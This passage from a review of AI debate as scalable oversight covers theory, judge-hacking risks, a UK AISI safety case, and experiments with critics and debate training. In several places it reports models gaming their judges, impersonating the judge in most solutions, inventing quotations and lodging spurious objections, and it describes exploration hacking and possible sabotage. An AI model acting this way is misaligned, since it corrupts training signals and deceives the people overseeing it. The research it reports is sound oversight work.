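Alice writes out every elementary step of a computation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks only that step. If the computation has m steps, the pointer takes log₂ m bits and the check takes three more, so the judge reads log₂(m) + 3 bits. Building on this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate can efficiently settle exactly those problems for which the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the question's length. They also prove that this growth rate is close to the best possible when every bit of the question matters, and that letting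 the judge make random choices would barely help.

For a question one million bits long, they estimate that the judge reads about 20 bits, which is the lower limit because log₂ of a million is about 20. If the computation takes a trillion steps, their formula gives only 43 bits, but Alice would have to write out all trillion steps and Bob would have to find the false one.

The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not help with obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the bound holds for limited debaters, for questions about human values, or for a judge that is a language model whose workings the debaters can't see. They also call for tests of whether real models show the same pattern. The theorem limits how many places a judge has to look, but in a research argument one of those places might be a claim about whether an experiment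 was fair, and judging that takes much more than reading a few bits.

### Judge hacking and diverse juries

All of these guarantees depend on the judge being right about the claims the debate reaches. Judge hacking means winning the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. Kenton and colleagues saw this in training, when a model that argued unopposed learned to announce that the judge was convinced.

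The structure of debate can make a judge's errors do more harm. Suppose a judge is reliably wrong about 1% of the 1,024 questions at the bottom of the payment tree, or about ten of them. A random check would land on one of these about 1% of the time, but a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weak spots can try to steer every debate toward them. Letting an opponent choose the path makes both hidden flaws and the judge's blind spots easier to find. According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata showed in 2026 that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win under recursive debate protocols, and proposed diverse juries as a possible remedy.

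A jury, like a majority vote among copies in amplification, helps only if its members make different mistakes. Studies of AI judges outside debate suggest that such independence is hard to get. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated that the errors of copies of Qwen3 on one benchmark had a correlation ρ between 0.94 and 0.97. By the standard formula K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), seven such judges are worth little more than one independent judge. Mixing models from different families did not restore independence either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge did better than the panel, because the other votes mostly repeated one another's errors. In an early test on debates, Carro and colleagues found that discussion among seven AI judges improved their accuracy when the panel mixed different models and assigned personas, but not when all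 seven were copies of one model.

Even a higher average would not be enough. Debaters in training search for whatever wins, so a jury has to be reliable even on the claims it judges worst. As a complementary defence, UK AISI suggests letting debaters block questions that people are likely to answer with a systematic bias. That would narrow the range of questions debate can settle, and debaters would need a reason to block questions honestly.

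### What a safety case would need

Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch for UK AISI sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. It imagines a company that uses an AI agent for its own AI research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing what would take a person one to two weeks. It sends back a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments and assumes that the agent is not extremely superhuman. This scenario is roughly the situation at the handover.

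| Condition | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Good human input | People's verdicts contain little systematic error | Missing |
| Exploration guarantees | Debaters do not hold back strong arguments during training | Missing, with no reliable method known |
| A solution to obfuscation | Long false arguments do not win | Partial: a theoretical result for stable questions |
| Continued online training | The developer keeps judging and retraining the system while using it | Feasible, but the developer would have to show that it works |
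| Low-stakes use | A small number of errors cannot cause serious harm | Plausible for an isolated research agent |

UK AISI expected good human input to be among the hardest conditions to meet, because people share biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories, and manipulative styles of argument moved their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

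Exploration guarantees are meant to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might always withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it. The debates would then settle into a stable pattern that only looked like the best possible play. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater starts losing heavily, the earlier training missed strong moves. Even if debaters withhold nothing, ordinary training methods may not reach the best play in a reasonable time, since UK AISI found only weak evidence that they can.

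Online training should stop the agent's error rate from rising as the work changes, and the low-stakes condition limits what the remaining errors can do. In online training, the company holds debates about the agent's answers and actions during use and retrains it on the results. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad, a run has 200 actions, and sabotaging a paper takes five bad ones. If errors are independent, about two runs in a million would contain that many. UK AISI assumes that the errors are as harmful as possible and resets the datacentre to prevent coordination between runs, but an average error rate still can't rule out a single run bad enough to matter. An agent that behaves perfectly in 999 runs and badly throughout the next also averages one bad action in 1,000.

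UK AISI concluded that the argument was not very strong with 2025 techniques. Without reliable human input and exploration guarantees, a developer could use debate to catch errors in AI research at the handover but could not base a safety claim on it. UK AISI expects the low-stakes condition to fail as well for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Retraining after a mistake does not help if one mistake can be catastrophic, so the developer would also need evidence that a system that behaves well in training will not act differently in use. UK AISI's early idea for such cases is to judge possible actions before the agent takes any of them.

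## Debate experiments with human and model judges

Theorems about debate assume perfect debaters and a reliable judge, while experiments measure how much a debate between ordinary debaters helps an ordinary judge. Researchers usually have two people or two existing language models argue, one for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and count how often the judge picks the right answer.

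Debate raised a judge's accuracy by 28 percentage points in one experiment and lowered it by 25 in another. The experiments differ in what the researchers compared debate with, whether the judge could see the disputed material, how the judges treated the arguments, and how well the debaters argued.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

The simplest comparison for debate is the same judge answering alone. The usual comparison is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions and then decides. A coin toss determines whether the consultant defends the right or wrong answer, and the judge isn't told which. In the payment example, the reviewer would hear one AI model argue that the change is safe, and would know that it might be arguing this only because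 of the toss.

Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the reviewer can't tell true answers from false ones and the model has learned to sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary use of AI has much the same structure, since a person often has to decide whether to accept a single model's answer.

Consultancy is easy to beat when a coin toss decides which side the consultant argues. The judge learns nothing from the side it argues, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time. If the consultant could choose its side and chose correctly 88% of the time, the same judge would be right 88% of the time. In debate, both sides are argued, so the judge always hears a case for the right answer, rather than only half the time as in consultancy with a coin toss.

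### The main results

In the 2022 experiment by Parrish and colleagues, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges answer questions from QuALITY, the reading test used in the sandwiching trial. Michael and colleagues got a better result a year later with skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science-fiction story and quote short passages from it, while the judge saw only their arguments and quotes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of story.

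Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three were reading tasks in which the text was hidden from the judge. Five covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the judge and debaters saw the same question. One combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and it also served as a judge, as did three weaker models.

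Two studies from 2026 also let the judge see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids. Carro and colleagues asked people and models about little-known developments in science and technology.

| Study and judge | Text hidden from judge | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
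|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people judging human debaters | Yes | 84% against 74% | Not measured; guessing gives 50% |
| Michael and colleagues: people judging GPT-4 | Yes | 78% against 80% | Not measured; guessing gives 50% |
| Khan and colleagues: people | Yes | 88% against 78% | 88% against 60% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 76% against 54% | 76% against 48% |
| Kenton and colleagues, reading tasks: four models | Yes | Debate better | Better for all but the weakest judge |
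| Kenton and colleagues, text tasks with nothing hidden: four models | No | Debate better | Better for one judge, no clear difference for one, worse for two |
| Elasky and colleagues: five models | No | 7 to 16 points better in three pairings, no effect in two | Not the main comparison |
| Carro and colleagues: people | No | 57.6% against 48.8% | Up from 41.3% to 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 79.0% against 76.6% | Down from 85.3% to 79.0% |

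The points for Elasky and colleagues are on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, rather than on accuracy. The 2023 comparison was also not fully controlled, because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February but added consultancy only in June, and the group of debaters changed over the months.

### Hidden information

Debate has most clearly improved on the judge alone when the judge can't see the text being debated, because such a judge starts near chance and has a lot to gain from debaters who quote it. Khan and colleagues gave debaters a tool that marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Compared with seeing both arguments and quotations, model judges did worse with only the arguments and better with only the quotations, which suggests that the arguments mostly helped the wrong side in that setting.

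The human judges' mistakes also suggest that finding evidence matters. In two-thirds of the debates they judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer made poor use of the text, for instance by missing a passage that settled the question. In about three-quarters of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge failed to get the decisive passage out of a consultant who was avoiding it. A judge who found no contrary evidence couldn't tell whether there was none or the consultant was hiding it.

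Much of debate's gain on these stories therefore comes from debaters finding and quoting relevant passages for the judge. This has little value for a judge that can read the text itself, including models that can take in a whole novel. GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.5% with the full story and 76% after a debate, and all four model judges in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues did best when they simply read the article.

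With today's systems, debate could help someone who has one hour to review 3,000 changed lines of code, provided that the debaters can point to evidence the reviewer can check. Human debaters in the 2023 experiment revealed only 3.5% of a story on average, and judges reached a decision in 2.7 rounds, compared with four in consultancy. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story, and a judge who had not read the original could not tell. Code suits debate well in this respect because a reviewer can open the file at the line a debater cites.

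Hidden information doesn't fully explain when debate helps. The 2022 debates brought no gain, although they used the same reading test as the later successes. In 2023, GPT-4 did no better as a debater than as a consultant, even though the text was hidden from the judges. Debate also improved some judges' verdicts on programming problems they could read in full.

### Letting the AI choose its side

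Kenton and colleagues tested how much of debate's lead over consultancy came from assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss. They compared two formats in which the stronger model argued for the answer it chose itself. In open consultancy it argued alone, and in open debate an opponent argued for the other answer. The stronger model chose correctly on 88% of reading questions, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, and 71% of questions with images. Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching trial resembled open consultancy because its participants consulted an assistant that had not been told to defend a false answer.

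Under these rules, debate no longer outperformed consultancy. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate after open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and the weaker judges did worse with debate. Judges in open consultancy tended to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. Judges in open debate rejected right answers slightly more often, but they also rejected many more of the wrong ones.

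Suppose 88 of 100 answers are right. A judge who approves all of them scores 88% but catches none of the 12 errors. A second judge who wrongly rejects ten good answers but catches eight of the errors scores 86%. The first judge is good enough for a user who wants a quick answer, but the second is probably better for a developer who trains a model on the verdicts, because approving an error rewards the model for a wrong answer, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. The fewer errors a model makes, the harder it is to show that any oversight method improves overall accuracy, even if the remaining errors are the ones that matter most.

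Elasky and colleagues chose a measure that reflects this. For each class of answer, right and wrong, they compute an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

They then average the two scores to get the macro-F1. The judge who approves everything gets 0.94 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, an average of 0.47. The judge who catches eight errors gets 0.92 and 0.53, an average of about 0.73.

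### What a critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues also let models choose which position to argue, in both the debate condition and the baseline. A model proposes a solution and argues for it. In the debate condition, a critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees. The judge, always a weaker model than the debaters, then decides whether the solution is right. The baseline, open consultancy, is the same but without the critic.

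| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points, not significant |
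| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic had typically given the judges something specific to test, such as an input on which the program failed.

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the pairings that gained from those that didn't. First, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings that gained nothing, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge had to check the critic's claims. In a sample of transcripts, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise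 the disagreement as testimony instead of checking it. The judges that benefited kept checking at high rates. The capability gap, measured by how many problems each model could solve, doesn't explain the split, because the first pairing had the smallest gap and gained substantially. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them doesn't explain it either, because this was true of all five debaters.

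Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are very few. A property unrelated to the outcome would still have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. The two conditions also failed in the same pairings, so the data can't show whether one alone would be enough. The successful pairings were also the most capable in the set. The conditions are plausible mainly because a critic would have to meet them to be useful. A developer can measure both on a sample of problems with known answers before relying on debate.

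In the pairings where scores improved, judges who had seen the critic's output scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdicts directly. The judge matters when the developer can't trust the critic, but these experiments did not test that case, because the critics were free to agree and nobody had trained them to win.

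Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who saw the full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. Khan and colleagues and the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues also found that extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate. In theory, debate gets its power from depth, but so far the experiments have shown no more evidence of a benefit from depth than the trials of amplification did. One reason may be that a single counterexample is enough to prove a short program wrong, which leaves nothing to argue about. For work of this kind, a proposed answer, one independent critique and a verdict would give most of the benefit with less work.

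### How model judges go wrong

Models are worse judges than people in some ways that have little to do with the question being debated. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges were overconfident, preferred longer arguments, sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and occasionally believed quotations marked as unverified. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict tended to make them less accurate or make no difference. They guess that the weaker judges' own reasoning displaced better reasoning from the debaters.

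On text questions where no information was hidden from the judge, Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in that study, did better answering alone than judging a debate. So did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5 were weaker than the debaters but stronger than Gemma 7B, and of these two only GPT-3.5 gained significantly from debate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that standard training makes models good at answering questions but gives them little practice at judging debates. A result from Khan and colleagues gives this some support. GPT-3.5 became a better judge after they trained it on the correct verdicts for 569 debates between people, although training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it worse.

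Carro and colleagues found no consistent pattern across eight model judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, four other commercial models showed no significant change, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The commercial models already knew most of the answers, so debate had little room to help. To give it more room, the researchers instructed judges to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved by 7 and 10 points, and the other three commercial models did not change significantly. However, instructed beliefs are a poor substitute for real ones. The prompt told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to give it up if the debate was convincing enough, so the results partly measure how a model weighs two conflicting instructions.

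These findings matter most for the handover, when AI judges would have to do much of the checking. If a judge stops checking as soon as someone objects, a stronger debater won't improve its verdicts. Adding a critic to an automated pipeline without testing the judge could therefore produce more text without making the verdicts any better.

### People who already hold a view

Unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, reviewers of real AI work often start with opinions, some of them wrong. Rahman and colleagues studied this in 2025 with human and model judges whose views on the topic were either mainstream or sceptical. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy in that study, and model judges given a persona did better than people. The human judges gained less than in the 2026 study, though they started from higher accuracy.

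Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 participants. Some experiments used single judges and others used group discussions. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements on a subject such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), read one debate and then chose again. About half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

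The rise in accuracy under debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, is statistically significant (p = 0.028), while the small fall under consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%, is not. But the debate group started below chance, and people who guessed again would drift toward 50%, so guessing could account for up to 9 of the 16 points. The percentages suggest that the debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group 80. If so, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance (p is about 0.25). The experiment gives moderate evidence that debate corrects people's beliefs and weak evidence that it does so better than consultancy.

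Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. After the debate, they asked some participants about a different point within the same topic. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the corrected test against chance gives p = 1.0. They base their claim on the similarity between the 58.4% and the 57.6% for people asked about the debated point. However, the data are compatible with people doing anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better on the related question than on the debated one, and that range includes no transfer.

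Filtering verdicts by the judge's confidence is of more immediate use. In the 2026 study, keeping only judgments made with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. With the same cut-off, Khan and colleagues kept 65% of the questions and reached 94%. Judges can still be overconfident. In the 2023 experiment, those who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right 88% of the time. Pooling separate judgments helped in both of the later studies, with confidence-weighted votes reaching 65% accuracy in one and between 95% and 98% in the other. An organisation that can afford several reviewers per question could use both techniques now.

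### Whether better debaters help the judge

On the hidden-text stories, debate seems to need skilled debaters. When Michael and colleagues used people instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy was higher after debate (84% versus 78%) and lower after consultancy (74% versus 80%). GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and often failed to answer its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to recognize. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40% of cases.

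Khan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when the language models debating were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. They generated up to 32 versions of each argument, kept the one that a model rated most persuasive, and ranked 20 debaters of different strength in a tournament. Persuasiveness helps the judge in a debate because a better choice of quotations strengthens an argument for the right answer more than an argument for the wrong one.

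Debate's supporters hoped for this effect, but it was smaller outside those stories. In Kenton and colleagues' tournament, stronger debaters raised judges' accuracy somewhat on the reading tasks and hardly at all on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Choosing the best of four arguments made a debater more persuasive without making the judge noticeably more accurate. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model than any of the 2024 debaters, and most of their model judges still gained nothing. Developers had trained all these models to be honest, which may make them worse at lying and make debate look safer than it would be with a deceptive model.

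The results suggest that debate starts to help with a task once models can find faults that the judge would miss but can still confirm. Some models available in 2026 had reached that point in programming and grid puzzles. On science-fiction stories, GPT-4 had not reached it in 2023, but GPT-4 Turbo with selected arguments had by early 2024. Debate may stop helping when the debaters become far more capable than the judge. Carro and colleagues suggest that it works best within a middle range of capability gaps, since the weakest model judges lost accuracy in both their study and the one from 2024. Human judges don't fit this pattern well, because they probably faced the widest gap and still improved. Nobody has yet kept the same judges and widened the gap step by step on tasks where the judge sees everything the debaters see, which would show where such a range begins and ends.

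## Critics and debate used in training

A more accurate verdict is useful to a developer when it improves a model's training or catches a fault before release. The simplest part of debate, a single critic helping a single grader, has come closest to doing this.

### Critics that help human graders

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They then asked labellers to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms from the best model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With this help, labellers found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. The largest increase was in minor faults.

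For some summaries, the writer had hidden a fault on purpose, so the researchers could check whether labellers found it.

| Measure | Labeller alone | Labeller with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden faults found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

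The last row is most directly relevant to RLHF, because the reward model learns from human judgments of quality. But labellers with a critic still missed more than half of the hidden faults. They also made more mistaken criticisms, roughly 0.39 per misleading summary compared with 0.23 without a critic, because they made more criticisms overall and about the same share were valid.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better criticisms, but also wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. Labellers found no fault in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% for the worst models. On summaries, the critic's skill grew faster than the difficulty of its task, so larger models were better at criticising their own work. This pattern was less consistent on four artificial tasks, and the researchers had no strong reason to think it was a general law. They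 also didn't know whether it would hold if both the critic and the model that writes the answers were trained with reinforcement learning.

They also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could say what the flaw was. Models seemed able to detect some flaws that they didn't describe, and this gap did not clearly shrink as models got larger. In the payment example, a model might give the change a low chance of being safe without mentioning the lock. A reviewer who saw only that number would have no specific flaw to check.

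### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI tried critics on code from its own training data. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model and trained it mostly on planted bugs.

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and writes down what the bug is.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug at least once in three attempts.
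3. The contractor rates several critiques of the edited code.
4. The developers train a reward model on these ratings, then use it to train the critic by reinforcement learning.

Contractors know where the bug is, so they can tell a critique that found it from one that only sounds thorough. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good.

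The human reviewers in the comparison came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. Half had at least five years' experience with Python, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without CriticGPT's training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs, though they call the extrapolation naive.

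They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of it unrelated to code. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers called flawless. The comparison favours the critic somewhat, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Still, flagging answers that deserve a second look is useful when nobody can recheck them all.

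The critic's main drawback was that it reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms. When contractors edited the critic's output, the combined critiques caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and included fewer nonexistent ones, so the contractors helped mostly by discarding bad claims.

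False alarms waste more of a reviewer's time when real faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 code changes contain a serious fault, and a critic flags 80% of the faulty changes but also 30% of the sound ones. The reviewer gets 40 real warnings and 285 false ones. Checking all 325 at ten minutes each takes about 54 hours. Tests in which every program contains a planted bug don't show how much time reviewers would spend on false alarms about sound code.

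CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code without access to other files, so the experiment is only weak evidence about whether a critic would catch the missing lock in a change across forty files. McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether better reviews lead to a better model. That would have required training one model on ratings made with the critic and another on ratings made without it, which they considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own, which a reward model would learn.

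### What developers are known to do

For work that no program can score, such as creative writing, developers rely on labels from human experts, ratings from models, or both. Elasky and colleagues cite the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as an example. Using a model in place of a human rater is RLAIF, which doesn't involve a critic or an opponent unless the developer adds one.

There is less evidence that companies use critics in training. CriticGPT worked when McAleese and colleagues tested it for reviewing real ChatGPT data with the contractors who labelled that data, but they did not train a new assistant on the results. Irving says companies have trained partly against models' own critiques since o1, but this is an informed guess.

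In a post accompanying their 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why they expect one generation of AI models to judge the next. They point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too much for people to judge quickly, and that even code has qualities that tests don't capture, such as how easy it is to maintain. In their view, people would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. They call this their best guess about future development and do not present it as a description of how Google trains Gemini.

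### How a debate becomes a training signal

Debate training uses the judge's verdict to update both debaters, whereas a critic that reviews finished work can leave the model that produced it unchanged. Kenton and colleagues used the following procedure on competition mathematics.

1. The model, in the role of Alice, reasons privately about a problem and then writes a solution that the others can see.
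2. The same model, in the role of Bob, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. A weaker judge, which does not change during training, reads the problem, the solution and the critique. It votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
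5. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce what earned a high reward in each role.

Since users get only Alice's solution, it matters less whether Bob's critiques are honest than whether they lead Alice to better solutions.

Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a right solution, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A right solution earns a − b more reward on average than a wrong one, and this difference pushes training toward right solutions. Without a critic, the model can also gain reward by learning to make wrong solutions look right, which raises b. A critic is supposed to keep b low by pointing out errors to the judge.

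To track this, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the judge's decisions match whether the solutions are right. Suppose 73 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 68 of those and 8 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is about 0.66, and Alice, who gets a reward of 1 for each solution the judge accepts, has an average reward of 0.76. If she learns to persuade the judge, and it accepts 72 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, her average reward rises to 0.97 while the MCC falls to about 0.16. The developer would see the reward rise even though the solutions had not improved.

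### Early attempts at training debaters

The first attempts used reading-comprehension questions about a story hidden from the judge. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that debate training at Anthropic did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had more success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a model on debates against itself with a form of direct preference optimisation, which makes winning speeches more likely relative to losing ones.

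They hypothesized that better debaters would lead to more accurate verdicts, as long as skill at refuting grows along with skill at arguing. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents the same work. Judges did become more accurate as the debaters became stronger, but there was no such relation under consultancy. The debate result agrees with what Khan and colleagues found for debaters who chose the most persuasive of several arguments.

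The debaters in both projects had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The training could therefore improve their arguments but not their choice of answer. A developer who wants a model to give better answers has to let it propose its own answer and reward it according to the judge's verdict.

In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained a solver and a critic with the open model Qwen3-30B on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A solver can improve even when the critic misleads the judge. For example, if the critic's objections lower the chance that the judge accepts a correct solution from 90% to 40%, and a wrong one from 30% to 5%, the difference falls from 60 to 35 percentage points. The solver then learns from a weaker signal, but correct solutions are still more likely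 to be accepted than wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues see a limitation in the design. The untrained model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit.

### Less reward hacking at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the test problems. The model being trained started slightly below the judge's accuracy and soon exceeded it. The researchers compared debate with RLAIF, in which the same judge read only Alice's solution, and with training on an answer key, which served as an approximate upper limit.

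| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (debate) | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between RLAIF and the answer key, or about 45%. Two points is a small improvement, but debate's greater stability after the peak matters more. Under RLAIF, the judge's MCC fell steadily and accuracy declined while the reward kept rising, whereas under debate the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't tell when to stop RLAIF, which makes a method that holds its accuracy safer.

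In the RLAIF transcripts, the solver learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems faulty, and insert text written as if by the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, it impersonated them in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under debate, the solver did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The judge continued to work through the solutions step by step.

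Some of the delay in reward hacking could have come from slower training. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate for debate by three quarters. Only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training is less likely to explain why the solver's behaviour differed so much late in training. Two attempts to protect the judge without an opponent failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking than RLAIF, and asking the solver for numbered steps made accuracy peak lower and then fall rapidly.

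### The critic also exploits the judge

In the first trials, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew longer, which swayed the judge, and Bob soon won almost every debate while accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

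Such limits also restrict honest critics. In under 100 words, Bob could identify the missing lock and describe two requests that cause a double charge. He would have more trouble explaining a fault that arises from how four files interact. For tasks without known answers, the developer would also have to choose the limit without being able to check whether it improved accuracy.

Even with a limit, Bob quibbled about the wording of problems, though he also often pointed to steps that Alice really had skipped. In most runs he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely did later, because he was rewarded only for votes against Alice.

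Bob also had trouble convincing the judge of the truth. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob to classify solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do this accurately. When they instead rewarded him for leading the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. A critic can therefore recognise a fault and still fail to convey it, much like the summary critics that could detect faults they didn't describe. The rules of the experiment may have contributed, because only the final answer counted. Flawed reasoning can end in the right answer, so finding a flaw did not settle the verdict.

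The judge's ability affected how many turns were useful. With the ordinary judge, a rebuttal by Alice brought no benefit, as in the experiments without training. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Debate with a rebuttal kept this weaker judge accurate for longest, followed by debate with only a critique and then RLAIF. Training with the weaker judge and a rebuttal produced a solver almost as accurate as the one trained by debate with the ordinary judge.

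This is some of the first evidence that a deeper debate can compensate for a weaker judge, as the theory predicts. The transcripts are less encouraging, because Bob invented quotations when arguing before the weakened judge, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations. The judge did, however, pay more attention to the mathematics after reading both sides.

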